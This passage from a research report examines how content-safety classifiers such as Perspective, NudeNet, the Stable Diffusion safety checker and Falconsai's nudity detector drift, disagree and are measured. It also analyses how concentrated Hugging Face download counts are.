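| A baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Grading or testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

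Excluding critiques, 40% of the papers used Perspective to filter data for language models or to grade the models. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model's labels for the type of use matched the author's in 80% of cases, so the boundaries between the categories are approximate. The survey also doesn't cover companies that used Perspective without publishing a paper.

Several of the tool's limits mattered more in these new roles. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its published documentation did not mention. That is enough for most comments, but a developer who submitted a whole web page would have received a score for roughly its first paragraph. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores using a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. Gehman and colleagues interpreted a score as the probability that a text is toxic, but the scores would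 overstate that probability for ordinary web text, where toxicity is much rarer.

Scores in different languages were not comparable either. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A moderator using it would have acted on four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Hartmann and colleagues cite the opposite error in Hindi, where an insult scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97.

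### The same prompts, scored again

Jigsaw periodically retrained Perspective, which let it correct biases and account for new slang. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Users could not choose a version or see which one had produced a score.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless, and 232 went from harmless to toxic.

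The scores of the full sentences changed even more. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 sentences with scores of at least 0.75, but at most 5,228 still scored that high. Although the test was designed to cover the whole scale evenly, Perspective now gave most of its sentences low scores.

This experiment shows how much the scores changed but not whether they became more accurate. Many of the 10,000 prompts may have been false positives that Jigsaw had fixed, or the newer model may have missed abuse that the older one caught. Telling which would require human labels for the prompts whose scores changed.

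Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored HELM's stored output from 37 language models. HELM was only about six months old, but it added new models over time, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Its main toxicity measure, the share of a model's passages that Perspective flags, changed for 13 models, which altered the ranks of 24.

OpenAI's text-curie-001 changed the most. Its share of toxic passages fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic). Such a small difference could move it 12 places because many models had nearly identical scores. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Someone choosing between the best and worst models would have made the same choice with either set of scores, but the choice between two models in the lower half might have changed.

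Research on new methods was more vulnerable, because authors often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers. The published expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, was 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text months later and got 23.6%. A researcher who tested an identical method after the update and compared it with the published UDDIA figure would have reported a false improvement of almost 10 points.

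Mixing old and new scores can mislead even within a single test. Many researchers kept the published labels for the prompts and used the current version of Perspective only for the continuations. The "toxic" group then included thousands of prompts that that version scored as non-toxic. Models tend to write milder continuations of milder prompts, so they appeared safer than they would have with up-to-date labels.

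Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text with the scoring date, and rescoring all older results before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest that maintainers of public rankings keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

### The closure

These remedies work only while Perspective is running. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February 2026 and will shut the service down at the end of the year. It says it is doing so because AI has advanced and fewer people now want a separate tool for detecting toxicity, and adds that it is moving on to new challenges. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool.

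From January 2027, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score or produce a new one. Developers can still run RealToxicityPrompts on new language models, but they will need a different grader, so the results will not be comparable with those from the previous six years.

Hartmann and colleagues released an archive of scores that can help with part of this problem. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent Perspective 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and received scores for 5.9 million. Each record has six scores, such as toxicity, insult and threat, and includes the date of the request instead of a version number.

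Researchers can run another classifier on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective. They could also estimate which threshold on the new classifier flags about as many texts as 0.5 did on Perspective. But the archive can't provide scores for text that language models write in the future, and it covers only the final months of a service that changed repeatedly. It also contains record identifiers instead of texts, and some of the texts in datasets made up of tweet IDs are already gone.

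Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. If Jigsaw published the weights, Perspective would become a fixed open model like Detoxify, and researchers could repeat at least some of the old measurements.

### Should a grader stay the same?

A fixed open classifier avoids the problems that Pozzobon and colleagues found, as long as users record exactly which files they ran. But repeatable scores do not guarantee a fair comparison between old and new language models. Suppose an old model and a new one each write 100 toxic passages, and the new model uses more recent slang. A classifier that catches 90% of the older wording and 60% of the newer would flag 90 passages from the old model and 60 from the new one. The new model would look a third less toxic, even though the two are equally toxic.

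An updated grader could avoid this bias if its developers retrain it on current abuse and users rescore the older models' output with the new version. Perspective's users often could not tell when to rescore. If Jigsaw had numbered each version, kept the old ones available and published old and new scores for a shared set of texts, researchers could have separated changes in the language models from changes in the grader. Running old versions costs money, but most of the confusion came from unannounced updates, not from retraining.

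The right choice also depends on the task. A developer filtering new training data has little reason to reproduce scores from 2020 and should prefer the classifier that works best on current text. A public ranking should score every model with the same version of a classifier, with regular human checks to show when that version is too stale to use.

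## Nudity filters and meme detectors face generated images and new memes, 2022 to 2026

The use of image filters changed in much the same way as the use of Perspective. Developers had mostly trained the filters on pictures from the web. From 2022, people also ran them on the output of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and researchers used them to grade attempts to make those generators safer. In one benchmark, three nudity filters had F1 scores 5 to 11 points lower on generated images than on web images. Meme detectors lose far more when tested on another dataset, about 28 points on average. The only study in this report that tests memes from different months found almost no loss, but it covers a single year.

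### Filters made for web images

Yahoo released open_nsfw in September 2016. The Register (2016) reported that Yahoo's engineers knew of no earlier open model for finding "not safe for work" images. The model sorts images into safe and unsafe, and is small, with 5.9 million parameters according to Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*. Yahoo kept the training images private. It gave no guarantee of accuracy in the README for *open nsfw*, and advised developers there to build a test set around their own definition of a safe image and use it to choose a threshold.

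Yahoo last changed the repository in November 2018 and later archived it, according to Ecosyste.ms. Other programmers still adapt the model to newer software. *Open-NSFW 2*, for example, runs it in Keras, a current machine-learning library, but the model itself dates from 2016, years before image generators became popular.

NudeNet, from the developer notAI-tech, is several models under one name. Earlier versions included a classifier that judged whole images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in that classifier's training data. The current version is a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box one of 18 labels, such as "exposed belly" or "female face".

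NudeNet's detector uses YOLOv8, an object-recognition model from 2023, so its weights must be newer than the February 2021 release. The piwheels page for *nudenet* lists no other releases until September 2023, and the latest is version 3.4.2, from July 2024. On notAI-tech's *NudeNet* page, the developer says other work has left little time for the project and asks for help maintaining it.

### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker works

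The research group CompVis published a safety checker for Stable Diffusion in 2022. The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that describes it get similar embeddings, so the checker can compare an image with a stored concept. The code from Hugging Face (2023) does this in four steps:

1. CLIP turns the image into an embedding, v.
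2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between v and each of 20 stored concept embeddings. For a concept c, this is v · c / (|v| |c|), which is higher the more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.
3. Three of the 20 are "special care" concepts. If the image's similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker sets an adjustment, a, to 0.01. Otherwise a is 0.
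4. For each of the other 17 concepts, the checker computes similarity − threshold + a. If any result is above 0, it flags the image.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200. The difference is −0.005, so the image passes. A match with a special-care concept never blocks an image by itself, but here it would raise the result to 0.005, and the checker would flag the image.

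The code marks the concept embeddings and their thresholds as fixed, so neither ordinary training nor use would change them. The checker therefore can't learn to recognize kinds of images that its 17 concepts don't cover, or adjust its thresholds when a new generator produces the same subject in a style that CLIP places a little further from the concept.

A developer could make such changes by hand. Adding a concept would take one more embedding and a threshold. According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but blocks more harmless images. Boykis (2022) saw this as a sign that content safety still ultimately depends on human judgment.

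Users have little information to help them correct the checker, because its files contain the concepts only as numbers. The developers hid the concepts on purpose, according to *sd nsfw*, which reproduces the Stable Diffusion v1 model card. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has only "More information needed" under training data, test data and results. An early 2025 copy of the file history, in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, shows that CompVis added the weights in 2022. The later changes were a new model card and a copy of the weights in another format.

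People have also attached the checker to later generators. Hugging Face's software for SDXL, a 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion, came without a checker, but a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* explains how to add the old one. Users did the same with version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, and one doubted that the checker was specific to any version. But its developers chose the thresholds before either generator came out.

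### UnsafeBench

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether filters like these work as well on generated images as on ordinary ones. They used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The keywords covered 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy, including sexual, violent and hateful images, self-harm, deception and spam.

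Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images and set aside 2,786 that they could not judge, which left 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, a measure that uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

They tested five existing image classifiers and three general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The table gives F1 scores for the sexual category, which seven of the eight cover.

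| Classifier | Training images | Web images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Undisclosed | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet, older classifier | Web | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | General | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | General | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
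| LLaVA | General | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

LLaVA did much better on generated images than on real ones, so generated images were not simply harder. MultiHeaded, whose training images all came from generators, also improved, which supports Qu and colleagues' view that the mismatch with the training images matters most. NSFW_Detector was trained on an earlier LAION collection, which may have helped it on the real images and so explain part of its gap.

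The share of unsafe images could also affect F1. Overall it was 36% for web images and 44% for generated ones, and a higher share normally raises F1, so the overall mix doesn't explain the drops. The share within the sexual category might differ, though. A selection effect may also have influenced the safety checker's result. If some Lexica users had the checker switched on, it would have blocked the nudity it recognized before anyone could upload it.

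The effect varied widely by category for Q16, a classifier for "morally negative" images that doesn't cover sexual content. Its F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.336 on hateful images but rose from 0.630 to 0.836 on shocking ones.

Many of the generated images that the filters misclassified were in an artistic style or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took unsafe web images that a filter had recognized and used Stable Diffusion to give them an oil-painting style of increasing strength. They also rearranged each image into grids of 4, 9 and 16 tiles. After discarding cases where the content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The filters generally recognized fewer images as the style got stronger or the grid got larger. The test is small, but unlike the main comparison, it changes the presentation while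 keeping the subject the same.

GPT-4V had the highest F1 across all the categories, 0.709, but cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images. Qu and colleagues therefore trained LLaVA further on their own labelled images. The resulting open model averaged 0.836 on five outside datasets, and GPT-4V averaged 0.830. But nearly all the generated images in their benchmark came from Stable Diffusion, so their results may not apply to newer generators.

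### NudeNet as a grader

Researchers have come to use NudeNet to evaluate image generators, roughly as they used Perspective to evaluate language models. In concept erasure research, they modify a generator so that it no longer draws something, such as nudity. They then give it prompts that used to produce nudity and count how often NudeNet still detects it. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes NudeNet as the field's standard evaluator.

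NudeNet is only a loose standard, because researchers choose different thresholds and count different labels. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45, *GEM* (2026) uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, to offset false positives. The nine labels in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) include exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone in a swimsuit can count as nudity. The paper that calls NudeNet the standard counts only female breasts, genitals and the anus.

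The choice of labels can change which method looks best. *ScaleErasure* (2026) gives the number of detections for each label, and the last column of the table gives the total for the four explicit labels. SLD-medium is one setting of the method from *Safe Latent Diffusion*.

| Generator | All nine labels | Four explicit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,042 | 286 |
| SLD-medium | 744 | 186 |
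| UCE | 646 | 326 |
| RECE | 549 | 264 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 79 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 36 |

Armpits account for 485 of the unmodified generator's 1,042 detections. UCE reduces detections by 38% and beats SLD-medium on the nine-label count, but it comes last on the four-label count, with 14% more explicit detections than the unmodified generator. The paper's main result holds because ScaleErasure does best on both counts, but the order of the weaker methods depends on which labels are counted.

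Several groups have also checked whether NudeNet's flags are accurate. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of a nudity detector on 300 easily recognizable nude images, each judged on six labels. The detector both missed nudity and reported nudity that was not there.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about false positives. *TEA* (2026) compares NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, on images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. On one set of prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. The paper suggests that FLUX's sharper, more realistic skin may trigger NudeNet, which works by detecting body parts. If so, NudeNet has become less reliable because generators improved. LlavaGuard may also be more lenient, so the gap does not measure NudeNet's error rate.

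*VisualErase* (2026) has better evidence on that point. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from a modified generator under attack, but almost all of those flags were probably wrong, because a stricter check for recognizable explicit anatomy found none. On 83 validation images, that check had no false positives and found 15 of 19 explicit images, a recall of 79%. If three of the 118 images had been explicit, the check would have had only about a 1% chance of missing all three, assuming it is equally accurate there.

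*TEA* still uses NudeNet for its main results so that readers can compare them with those in earlier papers. Unlike Perspective, NudeNet comes in fixed versions, and *SHIFT* (2026) names the exact model, threshold and labels it uses. Even with these details reported, a method can score better by removing bare armpits.

### Why memes are hard to classify

A nudity filter can usually classify a picture from the image alone, but a meme detector also has to consider the caption, because a picture and a caption that are harmless separately can be hateful together. The caption "Time to take out the trash" is ordinary on a photo of a bin but hateful on a photo of a refugee family. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) argues that hateful memes also depend on a presupposed context, meaning something viewers must already believe or know to get the point.

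People put new captions on a familiar picture, or template, which can change its meaning while leaving most of its pixels the same. They also make new hateful memes by merging parts of several pictures. The Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature common on 4chan, has many such variants. Even this well-known symbol was among 58 hateful images in UnsafeBench that both Q16 and GPT-4V missed.

Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 tested whether models could interpret a meme's picture and caption together. Facebook built 10,000 memes from stock photos and included "benign confounders", which are copies of hateful memes with the picture or caption changed to make them harmless. If a caption is hateful on a photo of refugees but harmless on a photo of a bin, a model that reads only captions gives both memes the same answer and gets one wrong.

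*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) came fourth in the challenge with an AUC of 0.805. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reached 0.870 on the same dataset, though the challenge had two test sets, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. Researchers were still testing on the dataset in 2025, as in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*. Its memes were built in 2020, so progress on them is little evidence of how well detectors handle newer memes, or even real ones from the same period.

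In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took models trained on Facebook's memes and tested them on real memes from Pinterest. The models faced two problems unrelated to age. Facebook had supplied each caption as text, but on Pinterest a program had to read it from the picture, and its mistakes made the models less accurate. The Pinterest memes also included screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background.

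### Moving a detector to another dataset

Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, measured how well meme detectors transfer between datasets. They used Facebook's memes, HarMeme (3,544 real memes about Covid-19 and the US election) and MAMI (10,000 memes about women). They trained three models on each dataset and tested each one on all three datasets. The table gives macro F1 for Uniter, the model that transferred best on average.

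| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MAMI | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Facebook | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Across the three models, scores were about 0.28 lower on an unfamiliar dataset. A coin flip would give a macro F1 of roughly 0.5 on each test set, so most of the transferred models performed close to chance.

The performance that did transfer seems to have come from the captions. A BERT model trained only on hateful text, including Davidson and colleagues' tweets, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the captions alone, close to the meme detectors' results. The researchers estimated that text contributed 83% on average to one detector's decisions. They also altered 100 hateful memes of famous people to make them harmless. The same detector's F1 was on average 0.18 higher on memes with a new caption than on those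 with a new picture.

A meme detector that relies mainly on captions will probably miss new slang, as text classifiers do. It will also have trouble when people put a familiar caption on a new picture, which is an easy way to make a new meme.

### Memes from different months

Age seems to explain little of the loss between the three datasets, which appeared in papers from 2020, 2021 and 2022. In the German newspaper experiment, models lost accuracy on later comments but hardly any on earlier ones. Uniter, by contrast, did about equally badly in both directions between HarMeme and MAMI, scoring 0.45 and 0.47. The two datasets differ in topic and in what counts as hateful, which would hurt a model in either direction.

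Isolating the effect of time requires memes from different dates that come from one source and are labelled in the same way. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, found no usable dataset of this kind, so they made one. They collected Twitter memes from 2025 and randomly chose 500 from each quarter. Three experienced researchers labelled them with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

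Their method, RepMD, starts with older memes that several vision-language models misjudged. A larger model works out how someone might have designed each one, for example by attaching a general complaint to a particular ethnic group. RepMD stores these design steps and gives the relevant ones to a vision-language model when it judges a new meme. The method is based on the idea that pictures and slang change faster than the ways people construct insults.

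When Jiang and colleagues used design steps from one quarter on memes from other quarters, accuracy rose by 0.3%. In a separate test on a public dataset, switching to unfamiliar types of harmful meme lowered accuracy by 2.1%. A change of quarter therefore seems to have mattered less than a change in the type of meme, at least for this method.

That result doesn't show that older meme detectors age well. RepMD relies on large, recent models whose training data may cover the events behind a meme, and the quarters are at most a year apart. A detector trained on Facebook's memes learned from a fixed set of examples from 2020 and encodes much less general knowledge. None of these studies compared such a detector with one trained on newer memes, as the text experiments did.

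## How few models take most of the downloads, 2022 to 2026

Websites rarely announce which safety classifier they run, so the main public evidence of use is Hugging Face's download counts. In October 2025, 1,000 of the site's two million models accounted for 78% of all downloads, and a nudity detector from Falcons.ai was the seventh most downloaded. But Hugging Face counts file requests, including automated ones, so a model with 50 million downloads may have far fewer users.

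### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a few designated files, according to its *Models Download Stats*. These files vary by software library, and the default is a small configuration file such as config.json. Counting every file would count the same user many times, because a model's repository often holds several versions of the weights. Both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which only ask for details such as its size, count as downloads. A program that already has the model can therefore add a download just by checking whether its copy is up to date.

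Download counts don't reliably measure how much a model is used. A company that starts 100 temporary servers every hour, each loading a classifier from the hub, would add 72,000 downloads in 30 days, nearly as many as the 74,822 that Detoxify's unbiased model had in a month. Another company could download the same model once, check a billion comments on its own machines, and add only one download to the count.

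The counter can also overcount or undercount. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak reported 11 downloads of a private model that its owner had only looked at. A reply from Hugging Face explained that the demo service on the model's page was raising the count. According to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a model can show no downloads because its repository lacks a file that the hub tracks to count them.

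Even all-time download totals can fall. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) reports that three popular models lost between 3.6% and 10.4% of theirs over five days that June. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue.

### Whether downloads still track use

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) rely on downloads, although they acknowledge that bots and automated software tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, and that the counts miss use by companies with their own stored copies. They argue that all their other usage data correlates strongly with downloads and shows the same trends. For example, Chinese language models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 both in downloads and in the amount of text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

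Downloads and use agree less closely for individual developers. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second to Alibaba's Qwen, yet Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter was zero in January 2026. OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so Llama may have had some use below that cutoff. Downloads therefore seem more reliable for showing broad trends than for ranking particular models.

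Lambert and Brand also leave classifiers out of the roughly 1,500 language models they track, explaining that small models such as classifiers can dominate download numbers while contributing little to technical progress. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means nobody has shown the same correlation for safety classifiers. Most safety classifiers are small, so automated requests probably distort their download counts more.

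*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove many repeated requests. It counted each user at most once a day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The public counters showed 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025. The two totals cover slightly different periods, but the gap suggests that around 95% of the raw count is repeat requests on the same day.

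Some of the remaining downloads don't reflect real use. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests kept downloading a small Meta model that hardly anyone used. For many of their results, they therefore count only downloads in a model's first year. This is a sensible way to find which new models are popular, but it would hide the continued use of stale classifiers. If a website installed Detoxify in 2021 and still loads it every day, its downloads would disappear from the figures in 2022.

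### How concentrated the downloads are

Bourdois (2025), in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, added up the site's public download counters on 1 October 2025. Fifty companies, universities and individuals accounted for 80.22% of all downloads. They had published 72,423 models, but 1,000 of those models made up nearly all of their downloads.

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers a single month instead. As of 9 July 2026, the 3,000 most downloaded models had been downloaded 2.81 billion times in total over the previous 30 days. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that turns sentences into embeddings, accounted for 255 million of those downloads. The model in 3,000th place had 71,206, so the company with 100 temporary servers could by itself put an otherwise unused classifier in the top 3,000.

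The newest figures come from Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026). According to a summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of the hub's 2.96 million repositories received 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

| Date | Downloads counted | Share | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to August 2025 | Whole hub, one per user per day | 49.6% | 2,875 models (Longpre and colleagues) |
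| 1 October 2025 | Whole hub, all requests to date | 80.22% | 50 entities (Bourdois) |
| 1 October 2025 | Whole hub, all requests to date | 77.89% | 1,000 models (Bourdois) |
| 9 July 2026 | Top 3,000 models, previous 30 days | 53.4% | 100 models (Friedman) |
| Summer 2026 | Whole hub, all requests | 99.2% | About 44,000 repositories (The AI Wire) |

The third row is stronger evidence of concentration than the last, because its 1,000 models are about 0.05% of the hub. The last row covers 1.5% of the hub, which is still a lot of models, so it mainly shows that most uploads get almost no use. Because the rows count different things, they can't show whether concentration increased between 2025 and 2026.

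The paper by Longpre and colleagues attributes the 49.6% in the first row to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the hub. They combined lists of the 200 most downloaded models for each of 265 weeks, and the total came to far more than 200 because the top models changed from week to week. Hugging Face's post *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the same share to the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats this. The post's figure is almost certainly a mistake, since all four of the post's writers also worked on the paper. The 49.6% is therefore not evidence that a few hundred models take half of the raw requests, though Friedman's figures suggest they may well do so.

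By one measure, concentration has fallen. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied. After the release of Stable Diffusion, thousands of people began publishing adapted versions of image generators and, later, of language models. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 eventually grew from 20% to more than half. This result covers only models in their first year, so it shows more variety among new models but is weak evidence about old ones.

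Old models still lead in raw downloads. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models in summer 2026 dated from 2022, and none dated from 2026. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is up to date.

### Falconsai's nudity detector

Falcons.ai created the repository for its detector, *nsfw_image_detection* (2023), on 13 October 2023. According to its model card, *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, the company further trained a general image model from Google on about 80,000 images labelled "normal" or "nsfw". Falcons.ai keeps the images private, and the card has no information on where they came from, who labelled them or whether they included drawings. It defines "nsfw" only as "explicit or inappropriate content", so a user can't tell how the annotators would have labelled a swimsuit photo or a medical picture.

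The card reports an accuracy of 98.04%. The test ran for 305 seconds at 52.46 images a second, which works out at 16,000 images and 314 mistakes. Falcons.ai probably held back these images from its own collection of 80,000, a fifth of the total. If so, the result shows how well the model does on more images from the same source, not on a user's website.

The card doesn't list missed nudity and false alarms separately. On a website where 1% of uploads are explicit, if the model caught 98% of explicit images and flagged 2% of harmless ones, only about a third of its flags would be right, for the same reason as in the earlier forum example.

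In February 2025, Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) reported 50.8 million downloads of a nudity detector in 28 days and took them as a sign of trust in its developer. That is 21 downloads a second, or about four for each of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025, although people can download public models without an account. The downloads more likely came from automated loading than from tens of millions of people choosing the model.

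A commenter on Bourdois' article was surprised that Falcons.ai ranked so high, and Bourdois replied that he didn't know who was using the detector so heavily. The detector is missing from Longpre and colleagues' all-time top ten. Their method excludes repeated requests and anything after October 2024, when the detector was a year old. Either exclusion could explain its absence.

The monthly count has since fallen sharply:

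| Date | Downloads in about a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50.8 million | Middle East AI News |
| March 2026 | 45.7 million | Hugging Face's model listing |
| April 2026 | 35.8 million | techfordev's *nsfw_image_detection* |
| June 2026 | 6.2 million | Model card |

The techfordev directory labels its download figure "all-time", but that can't be right, because the model had already been downloaded more times than that in a single month.

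People were still using the detector on Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers, after its Hugging Face downloads fell 87% between March and June. Replicate's page for the detector showed 133.6 million runs in July 2026 and 154.8 million in September, so customers ran it about 21 million times in roughly two months. The fall in downloads therefore may not mean that people were abandoning the detector. One large operator may have started keeping its own copy instead of fetching the model from Hugging Face, and the problems with the hub's statistics in June could also have contributed.

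Replicate's figures cover only one service, and Microsoft's Azure also offers the model, according to Hugging Face's *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*. Adding Hugging Face downloads to Replicate runs would not give a meaningful total, because one download can be used for any number of runs.

### A newer version that few people download

Falcons.ai has made few changes to the original detector. In May 2024, breadlicker45 asked about a larger version in *Will a bigger model be trained?*, and the company answered, "Not in the works currently". It later added a second version based on YOLO, the family of object-recognition models that NudeNet also uses. In June 2026, the model card still described the same 80,000 images and the same accuracy.

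The company eventually trained a replacement and published it in a separate repository. The card, *Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection for NSFW Image Classification (2026 Edition)* (2026), reports 1.25 million training images, including digital art, and an accuracy of 99.71%. That would mean about one-seventh as many mistakes as the earlier version made. But the card doesn't make clear whether the company tested both versions on the same images, so part of the improvement could come from an easier test.

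The new version, *nsfw_image_detection_26*, had 711 monthly downloads in May 2026. The old one had 6.2 million in June, nearly 9,000 times as many. Existing programs will keep requesting the old model by name until somebody edits them. The new version also requires users to log in and share their contact details, which an automated system can't do without extra setup. Users who try to switch may also struggle because the example code on the model card uses the wrong name, "nsfw_image_detection_2026".

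### Downloads of other safety classifiers

Other classifiers with known counts have far fewer downloads. The nearest comparison is another nudity classifier, giacomoarienti/nsfw-classifier, which Hugging Face listed in June 2026 with 159,000 downloads in a month. Falconsai's detector had 39 times as many, even after its downloads fell.

For text classifiers, textdetox's *Toxicity Classifiers*, a collection of models on the hub, shows monthly counts from December 2024:

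| Model | Language | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier | English | 77,400 |
| s-nlp/russian_toxicity_classifier | Russian | 13,000 |
| textdetox/xlmr-large-toxicity-classifier | Several | 11,800 |
| dardem/xlm-roberta-large-uk-toxicity | Ukrainian | 44 |

The English model in the table had about as many downloads as Detoxify's unbiased model. The Ukrainian model had so few that its users are unlikely to benefit from others finding its mistakes. These counts don't show which model a website should choose. Repeated downloads by a handful of automated systems could reverse the order of the first three.

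A model's own download count misses some reuse because people upload copies, and the hub counts their downloads separately. For example, the card of *offline safety toxic bert* repeats Detoxify's text. If the weights are copies too, they have the same faults as the original.

### Does popularity bring scrutiny?

If thousands of people use the same classifier, some of them should notice its mistakes and warn the others, as has happened with earlier tools. NudeNet was popular enough that researchers checked its flags and a charity examined its training images, and Perspective's users found that its scores had changed.

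Popular models also tend to have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular models had longer model cards, with more code examples and more links to papers. The comparison can't show whether good documentation attracts users or whether developers with many users put more work into it. Length is also a crude measure of quality. Falcons.ai's card, for example, describes the training settings in detail but not where the images came from.

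The detector is popular but has received little visible scrutiny on the hub. Its page had a public discussion tab in 2024, with nine threads on one copy of *nsfw_image_detection*. The tab was gone by February 2025, so users could no longer report mistakes publicly there. UnsafeBench, the largest comparison of image filters described earlier, didn't include the detector either.

Part of the reason may be that most downloads come from programs, which don't read model cards or notice odd results. Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between downloads and likes, which people give by hand. The AI Wire reports that just one model was in the top 25 for both in summer 2026.

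Concentration does make models easier to compare. The search company Marqo compared its own detector, *nsfw-image-detection-384*, with Falconsai's model because many users already knew that one. But Marqo used its own images and its own definition of "nsfw", which it acknowledges may not suit everyone. A model has an advantage on data its developer collected, so an independent test set would give a fairer result.

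Updating a popular model in place could also be an efficient way to deliver improvements, because programs that load a model by name usually get the latest files from its repository. If Falcons.ai had put its new weights in the old repository, many users would have received them without doing anything. But their scores would have changed without warning, as happened to Perspective's users. Publishing a separate version avoids this problem but leaves nearly everyone on the old one.

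### The same mistakes on many websites

The main argument against concentration is that websites using the same classifier make the same mistakes. For example, ten websites might each wrongly block 2% of harmless photos. If they all use the same model and threshold, they block the same 2%. If they use ten different models with independent errors, about 18% of harmless photos are blocked on at least one website (1 − 0.98^10), but practically none are blocked on all ten.

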